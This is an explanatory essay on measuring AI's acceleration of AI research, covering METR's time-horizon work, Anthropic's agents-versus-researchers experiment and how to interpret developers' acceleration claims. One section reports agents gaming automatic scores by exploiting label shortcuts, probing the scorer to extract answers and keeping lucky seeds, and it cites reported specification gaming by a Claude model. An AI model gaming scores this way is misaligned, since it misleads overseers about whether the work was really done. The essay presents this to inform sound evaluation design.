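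The human times are also uncertain. METR averaged the times of the people who succeeded and left out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rapid improvement is much better established than the exact horizon.

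Work that software can't score is still harder for agents, though Kinniment and colleagues found improvement there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) separately found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

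Epoch AI found a similar limit when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. In 2024, whether agents or people did better depended on the time budget, but by late 2026 it depended more on whether software could check the answer.

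### Anthropic's nine agents and two researchers

In Anthropic's April 2026 project, agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. The project resembles a trial with an agents-only arm and a people-only arm, and Wen and colleagues describe it in enough detail for readers to check how close the resemblance is.

Each side had to train a strong model, using only a weaker model's judgements, to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Both models were small. The formula behind the two percentages is:

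score = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the weak model's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a method that reached 64.6% would score 0.23, and one that reached 79.4% would score 0.97.

The two researchers, who were among the paper's authors, spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. The nine agents then had five days and could submit answers for scoring any number of times.

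People did much of the work before the agents started. They chose the problem and the scoring, built the datasets, tried to remove patterns that would give away the answers, and supplied code for the methods they had already tuned. In its summary, Anthropic describes the agents' five days as "further" days and starts the graph of their progress at the researchers' score. The agents therefore built on the people's work instead of competing from the same starting point.

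The treatment was thus nine Opus 4.6 agents with directions and code from researchers, a shared forum and unlimited scoring. The comparator was two researchers who spent a week adapting published methods. They weren't asked to invent new ones, and they didn't have the same starting code or the $18,000 that the agents used. The experiment convincingly shows that agents can make large improvements on a problem of this kind. Because of these differences, and because it covered only one problem, it can't show how much better agents are than people.

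The mismatch in money may be smaller than the mismatch in hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of a person's time, compared with the roughly 80 hours that two people work in an ordinary week. This comparison leaves out the researchers' compute and the time people spent preparing the agents' problem, so nobody can calculate a proper ratio per dollar.

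Not all of the agents' ideas worked when tried elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding problems, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best idea worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried a different idea, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences badly and that the idea may still be sound. But the project had not yet produced an accepted result for a company that wanted a method for its products.

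A fairer version would use several problems. For each one, the company would give new researchers and a group of agents the same starting code, access to scoring and total budget, then test each side's best methods on a larger model. It would also assign a person to lightly oversee a second group of agents, to test whether she steers them towards methods that still work on the larger model.

### Can an overseer make the result worse?

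*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This last difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

The average combines gains and losses. Adding AI tended to improve people's results when people were the better performers, but adding people tended to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. Combining the two also worsened results in tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

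One explanation is that people don't know when to overrule the AI. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 decisions right and a person overrules it on 20. If she corrects 5 mistakes but reverses 15 correct decisions, only 80 are right. The combination does worse than the AI alone, even though she caught half of its errors.

This could happen when agents are better at a project than their overseer. The overseer might stop an unusual experiment that would have worked, or insist on a familiar method. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed workflow, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea in a smaller experiment. This evidence is preliminary, but it fits the older finding.

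Other evidence from the same project suggests the opposite, because the agents did better when people gave them different starting points. A person can help in this way without being better at the work than the agents, since she only needs to notice that nine agents are about to try the same thing.

The 2024 average is a poor forecast for agent oversight because its experiments predate agents that could run a research project, and many concerned separate decisions, such as classifying an image. An overseer makes a few choices that affect weeks of work, so a single correction can rescue or ruin a project. The average is still a reason to measure an overseer's help. Comparing agents alone with agents under light oversight does this directly, and logs of the overseer's interventions can show which kinds helped.

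An overseer may be worth having even if she lowers the success rate slightly, because she can stop agents from deleting data, using forbidden information or damaging shared systems. An average of accepted results may not reflect such incidents, so a trial should count them separately in every arm.

### Why automatic scores favour agents

In these studies, agents do best on projects with automatic scores. Some of that advantage is real, because agents are very good at improving a clear measure. But a trial made up only of such projects will exaggerate how well agents do research in general.

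Agents can use an automatic score to learn from hundreds of attempts, day and night, at little cost, and to pick the best one. An agent that produces one excellent method and 99 poor ones does very well if software can find the excellent one, and badly if a person has to read all hundred. Developers also train models on work that software can score. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

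People also have to choose the question and build a reliable score before the agents start. If nobody counts those hours, the comparison understates the work behind the agents' results.

The mix of projects can change which arm has the higher success rate. In another invented example, agents succeed in 70% of projects with automatic scores and 25% of those that need human judgement, while people succeed in 50% of the first kind and 55% of the second.

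| Projects in the trial | Accepted results from agents | Accepted results from people | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 scored, 10 judged | 23.5 | 20.5 | 1.15 |
| 20 scored, 20 judged | 19 | 21 | 0.90 |
| 10 scored, 30 judged | 14.5 | 21.5 | 0.67 |

Chan and colleagues likewise observe that well-defined work that agents can divide among themselves favours autonomy, while long and ambiguous work favours collaboration. A company should draw its projects at random from the work it plans to do, and report results for the two kinds of work separately so that a reader whose company has a different mix can calculate a result that applies to it.

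### Agents that raise the score without doing the work

Automatic scores also reward shortcuts. In the Anthropic project, agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could predict labels without using the weak model's judgement. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Both shortcuts raise the score but don't help with supervising a stronger model.

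Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring system. Each test item had two possible labels, so an agent could submit each one in turn, keep everything else the same, and see which scored higher. One agent did this for the five items it was least sure about. Wen and colleagues had removed the labels from the agents' workspace but had not predicted any of these shortcuts.

Only extreme limits on submissions, such as about ten over hundreds of hours, suppressed the shortcuts. Under practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Other researchers have seen similar behaviour in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. According to the title of their post, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 was state of the art (SOTA) both at the task and at exploiting its rules.

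Some false gains involve no obvious cheating. Training a model usually involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and a number called the seed controls them. Agents in the Anthropic project sometimes tried many seeds and kept the best. Suppose a method is no better than the old one, but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 100 seeds will score about 2.5 points above the method's true average, and the best of five about 1.2 points above. Even if every arm follows the same practice, the one with more attempts gains more from luck. Running the chosen method again with fresh seeds removes this advantage.

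### Deciding which results to accept

Passing an automatic test does not guarantee that a result will be accepted. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The software's maintainers would not have merged roughly half of these changes. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an algorithm scores it.

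The experimenter should write the standard for acceptance before the trial and apply it to every arm. It might look like this.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The result answers the original question | Reviewers compare it with the question written before the trial |
| Somebody else can reproduce it | A researcher from outside the trial repeats the main experiment with fresh seeds |
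| It works on new data | The experimenter runs a final test that no arm has seen, and runs it only once |
| Others can build on it | A colleague tries to use it and records how long that takes |
| The work was genuine | An auditor searches the code and logs for shortcuts |

A careful negative result from any arm should count if it answers the question. Each arm submits one result per project, so agents can't improve their chances by sending reviewers ten results. Each arm's cost should include the hours reviewers and auditors spend on its work.

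Reviewers should not know who did the work, because their opinion of AI may affect how hard they look for mistakes in its code and how readily they forgive them. Agents and people often write differently, so besides removing names, an editor can put every report into one template and remove comments that reveal the author. After the review, the experimenter asks reviewers to guess which arm produced each report. In a trial with four equal arms, random guesses would be right 25% of the time. If reviewers are right 60% of the time, the blinding has failed, and the experimenter should say so in the write-up.

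Two reviewers should judge each project separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the standard is too vague. It helps to have them try the standard on a few old projects first, including some whose results later turned out to be wrong.

Auditors have to search for shortcuts after the reviewers give their verdicts, because the logs show which arm did the work. When METR measures time horizons, it flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then check them. A trial needs the same checks on people, who can also choose a lucky seed or tune a method to the test, because auditors who inspect only the agents' work will miss any cheating by people.

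A result that depends on a shortcut counts as a failure and stays in the analysis. Dropping the project would remove a failure from the agents' record, just as excluding takeovers does. The rule should cover only shortcuts that get around the purpose of the project, since finding an unexpected but valid method is good research. If somebody finds a flaw in the scoring during the trial, the experimenter should fix it for every arm and rescore results already submitted.

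## Reading a developer's claim about its own acceleration

AI developers mostly describe their own progress with figures that don't come from trials like these. Each figure still implies a treatment, a unit and a comparator, and identifying them usually shows what the figure measures. Anthropic published the four figures below within a few months of each other, and they range from under 2 to 52.

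| Claim | Treatment | Unit | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers merge eight times as much code (second quarter of 2026) | Everything that changed at Anthropic, including its models and tools | An average contributor's day | Anthropic's contributors in earlier years |
| Research staff produce about four times as much (March 2026) | Working with Mythos Preview | One person, who estimates her own output | The same person with no AI, on projects she would have done anyway |
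| Claude makes training code run about 52 times as fast (April 2026) | Mythos Preview working alone | One small program | The program before anyone improved it |
| Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (August 2026) | AI assistance throughout the company | The company's research as a whole | The same research without AI |

### Code, staff estimates and test scores

The code figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so it includes the effects of new staff and new kinds of work. Its baseline also varies between passages of *When AI builds itself*. One compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2025, although output per engineer had already begun to rise in 2025, and another compares it with 2024. Kwa notes that output then rose steeply, from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most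 of the code when output was at 2.5 times, so Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the later increase.

The average also depends on who is counted. Anthropic includes everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If 100 engineers each merge 800 lines a day, and 100 salespeople start merging 100 lines a day each, the average falls from 800 lines to 450 even though the company is merging more code. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise without anybody working faster, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have happened at Anthropic.

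The staff estimate has a much better comparator because Anthropic asked only about projects that people would have worked on regardless, which excludes work they do only because AI makes it quick. The answers are still opinions, and Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

People's memories of earlier gains are a reason for more caution. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial also believed AI was helping them, and they were wrong, though they were different people answering a different question. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The reasons included the sample size, the framing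 and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

The 52-fold figure measures how much Claude sped up a program, not an uplift. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. Mythos Preview's performance at optimising code is superhuman, but dividing 52 by 4 would not show how much more research Anthropic gets done, because most of its research isn't a search for faster code with a fixed test of success.

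Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had made a decision that went badly, and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that selecting for bad decisions means the test is not a like-for-like comparison of people and models, and uses it to compare models over time.

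### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses the right counterfactual for measuring uplift. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. This estimate covers the company's whole research effort, including time spent waiting for experiments, so the gain can be much smaller than staff report for their own work. Kwa calculates from Greenblatt's equation for labour and compute that everyone would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

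"Not yet by a factor of 2" gives only an upper limit. It would be true whether AI made research 1.1 or 1.97 times as fast. METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

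The date of the estimate also matters. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April, Anthropic had described the gain as "well short" of a sustained doubling. Its estimate rose to just below a doubling in about three months, so a month-old figure may already be too low.

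### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 is the most thorough outside attempt to measure a developer's acceleration. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the number of interviews at roughly 15. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

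The main published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Confidence interval, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
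| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |

The assumptions about difficulty matter because an index has no natural unit. If an analyst places the hardest tasks further apart on the scale, models that have recently begun to solve them appear to have improved more. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so an analyst can't tell from the data which one is right. The confidence interval also doesn't account for the choice of which models to include.

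METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear goals and answers that can be graded), though a rate of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. It is unclear how far the finding applies to open-ended work.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said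 many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### Anthropic compared with its own past

The 1.9 figure compares Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, whereas the risk report compares it with the pace of the same company without AI. The two comparisons would give the same answer only if Anthropic's pace would otherwise have stayed the same. Random assignment, as in METR's pilot with a fixed task, would solve this problem, but Anthropic's speedup in October 2025 was not randomly assigned, and much else at the company changed around the same time.

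Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later rate look higher by comparison. That would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training. However, the newest unreleased models make a lasting change more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

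News reports can also leave the comparison date unclear. Chan and Huamani write that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as "a year ago". That could mean November 2024, which is well inside METR's baseline, or November 2025, which is around the time the faster growth began.

METR tried to separate AI's contribution to the acceleration from other causes. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the finished models, as a cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

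If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration and the causes multiply, as they do in Greenblatt's equation, AI's part is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and the other causes contribute 1.9^0.2, or about 1.14. AI was already helping Anthropic's staff during the baseline period, so the 1.67 compares today's AI with the AI of 2024 and 2025. The effect compared with no AI would be larger. If the earlier AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast, it would be 1.67 × 1.2, or about 2.0.

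The treatment also differs from the one most of these trials would test. According to Brinsa, the speedup METR describes came mostly from people using AI in their own research, although staff also reported that AI was beginning to work more independently on some model training. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This is evidence about people who use AI to carry out their own ideas, so a company can't use it to estimate what it would gain by giving whole projects to agents.

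### Is extra compute a rival cause?

METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but the compute that researchers use for experiments could also have grown faster. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more experiment compute. Counting this increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

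The argument uses Greenblatt's equation, progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, in which the value of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI doubles effective labour, each additional chip becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test. If the price of chips stays the same, it pays to keep buying them until compute has doubled too. Progress then doubles, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. Measured by the exponents, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports the result of applying this split to METR's 80%. AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, compute accounts for 36%, and the other 20% remains unexplained.

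Interviews in METR's assessment support the mechanism. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. Another said AI let people try many more experiments at the same time. These comments suggest researchers wanted more compute, but don't show how much more they got.

The assumption about price is the weakest part of the argument, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The company must buy extra chips or divert them from training models or serving customers, so each further block may cost more than the last. According to Barlark, AI's share rises to 80% if the cost of additional compute increases about 2.5 times with every doubling. The equation gives a similar result. Suppose AI makes labour four times as effective, but compute is so expensive that the company increases it by only half. Labour then multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute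 multiplies it by 1.5^0.45, or 1.20. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for about 80% of their combined effect. If another fifth of the whole acceleration has different causes, labour accounts for about 64% of the whole.

Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading developer gave so little attention to its compute. That is a reasonable assumption about a company's priorities, but long waits for chips could delay even a company that wants to act quickly.

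Whether the extra compute counts as a rival cause depends on why the company bought it. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this growth came before AI was speeding up research substantially, and it includes compute for customers. Anthropic would have had more experiment compute in 2026 even without AI assistance. Only the part it bought because AI had made experiments more worthwhile is a consequence of that assistance.

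In an invented example, a company triples its experiment compute in a year, but would have only doubled it without AI. AI also makes its labour twice as effective. The table shows the pace of research calculated with Greenblatt's equation, ignoring that ideas tend to get harder to find.

| Situation | Effective labour | Experiment compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This year if the company had no AI | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
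| This year with no AI but all the compute it actually bought | 1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| This year as it happened | 2 | 3 | 2.40 |

Research goes 2.40 times as fast as last year. AI's total effect is 2.40/1.37, or 1.76, which includes both what AI does for labour and the extra compute the company bought because of AI. AI's direct effect is 2.40/1.64, or 1.46, which holds compute at its actual level and counts only what AI does for labour. Compute would have doubled without AI, so a fair estimate of AI's effect has to remove the speedup from that doubling. AI caused the further increase from two to three times last year's compute, so removing the speedup from that increase as well leaves only the direct effect.

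Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the results of the extra compute, since that compute was worth buying only once AI arrived. If so, METR's 80% would describe AI's total effect and Tadepalli's 44% its direct effect, and the two could agree about what happened at Anthropic.

A company deciding whether to give its researchers AI should use the total effect, minus the cost of the extra compute they will then ask for. The direct effect is more useful for predicting what a limit on experiment compute would do, since a company under such a limit could not buy more when AI made its researchers more productive. This is why Tadepalli thinks the finding supports regulation that restricts research compute.

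The direct effect can also depend on the level of compute, although it doesn't in Greenblatt's equation. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling labour multiplies the pace by 1.38 if compute stays the same and by 1.55 if the company would have doubled its compute anyway. Anyone who reports a direct effect should therefore say how much compute each side of the comparison has.

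A trial can measure either effect. If the experimenter gives some teams AI and fixes every team's experiment compute, she measures the direct effect. If she lets teams request more compute under the company's usual rules, she measures the total effect, and each team's requests show how much of it came through compute. For a whole company, the nearest substitute is to compare the compute plan that managers approved before AI became useful with what the company later bought. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much research AI leads, and how well people oversee agents. It also plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures. Regular reports on experiment compute would help settle this dispute if they included data from before the acceleration.

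### The threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy

These distinctions affect whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

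1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because METR found that progress was about twice as fast and judged that AI was probably most of the reason. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had earlier, on July 15, were low, but thought it plausible that those models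 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The verdict depends heavily on the comparator. The next table uses the central estimates, and its last row also uses the invented 1.2-fold gain from earlier AI.

| Comparator | Pace in October 2026 | Twice as fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times | Nearly |
| The same period, with other developers' models in the analysis | 1.4 times | No |
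| Anthropic today with its earlier AI, and no compute bought because of newer AI | 1.67 times | No |
| Anthropic today with its earlier AI and all its present compute | 1.33 times | No |
| Anthropic today with no AI, if earlier AI already made research 1.2 times as fast | 2.0 times | Yes |

The fourth row uses Tadepalli's 44% share, which gives 1.9^0.44, or 1.33. METR's estimate is uncertain enough to change any of these answers.

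The policy compares against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and none of these comparators exactly matches that. METR used the rate over nineteen months that included a slow stretch. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the 1.9 becomes 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. AI was also contributing something during METR's baseline, so a strict reading of the policy might require an older period. But the first condition also holds if Anthropic expects progress to become twice as fast, so the company doesn't have to wait for a measurement.

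The second condition treats AI and compute as separate causes, so whether it is met again depends on whether AI's total or direct effect is counted. If the compute that Anthropic bought because of AI counts as AI's effect, METR's 80% easily satisfies the condition. If that compute counts as a separate cause, AI's share is 44%. That is still the largest of the three parts, but whether it makes the acceleration "plausibly attributable" to AI is open to interpretation. The word "plausibly" suggests a low standard of proof, which makes sense for a policy meant to give warning before anyone can be certain.

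A threshold that excluded compute might not be crossed even if research sped up enormously. In July, before METR's assessment, Kwa considered what would happen if Anthropic's experiment compute rose eightfold over two years and its researchers became 3.5 times as fast. AI labour alone would only just double the pace of research, but the two together would make it about 5.1 times as fast. The combined figure matters more to someone worried about how quickly models are improving.

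Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' speed. Progress in capabilities comes partly from training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and AI speeds up only labour, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

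This is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but that agreement is weak support because staff answered with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI didn't lead the company to increase its experiment compute faster. If Tadepalli is right that it did, and compute rose in step with labour, a two- to threefold gain in labour would be enough at the start, before the adjustment for harder ideas. The dispute about compute therefore affects both how much credit AI gets and the estimate of how much it has sped up Anthropic's researchers.

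### Questions for any such claim

Suppose a developer announces that "AI agents have made our research three times as fast". In this invented case, a reader could ask:

1. **What did the agents do?** If people still ran the projects and used agents for parts of them, the claim is about assistance. The developer should also name the models and say whether "agents" includes the people who direct them.
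2. **What became faster?** It could be code per engineer, staff members' own tasks, accepted results or the capabilities of finished models. A threefold gain in one may be a much smaller gain in another.
3. **Faster than what?** Suppose the developer replies that its research is three times as fast as last year. The reader should then ask how fast it would be now without agents. If new staff and planned purchases of compute would have raised the pace to 1.5 times last year's, the agents' total effect is 3/1.5, or 2.
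4. **Did the agents lead the company to buy more compute?** If the compute it bought for this reason multiplied the pace by 1.25, the direct effect is 2/1.25, or 1.6. The developer should say which effect it means and include the cost of that compute.
5. **How much does the answer change under other reasonable choices?** A claim of 3 is much weaker if including other models, or starting the baseline six months earlier, gives 1.5. An interval that covers only measurement error leaves this out.
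6. **Who has seen the evidence?** An outside evaluator can make a claim more credible, but readers need to know what the company withheld, whether it could refuse requests, and which conclusions depend on evidence that nobody else can check.
7. **When was it true?** The reader should look for the last date the evidence covers, as well as the date of publication.

If the developer can't answer the third question, the threefold figure describes how its research has changed since last year, and the effect of its agents remains unknown.
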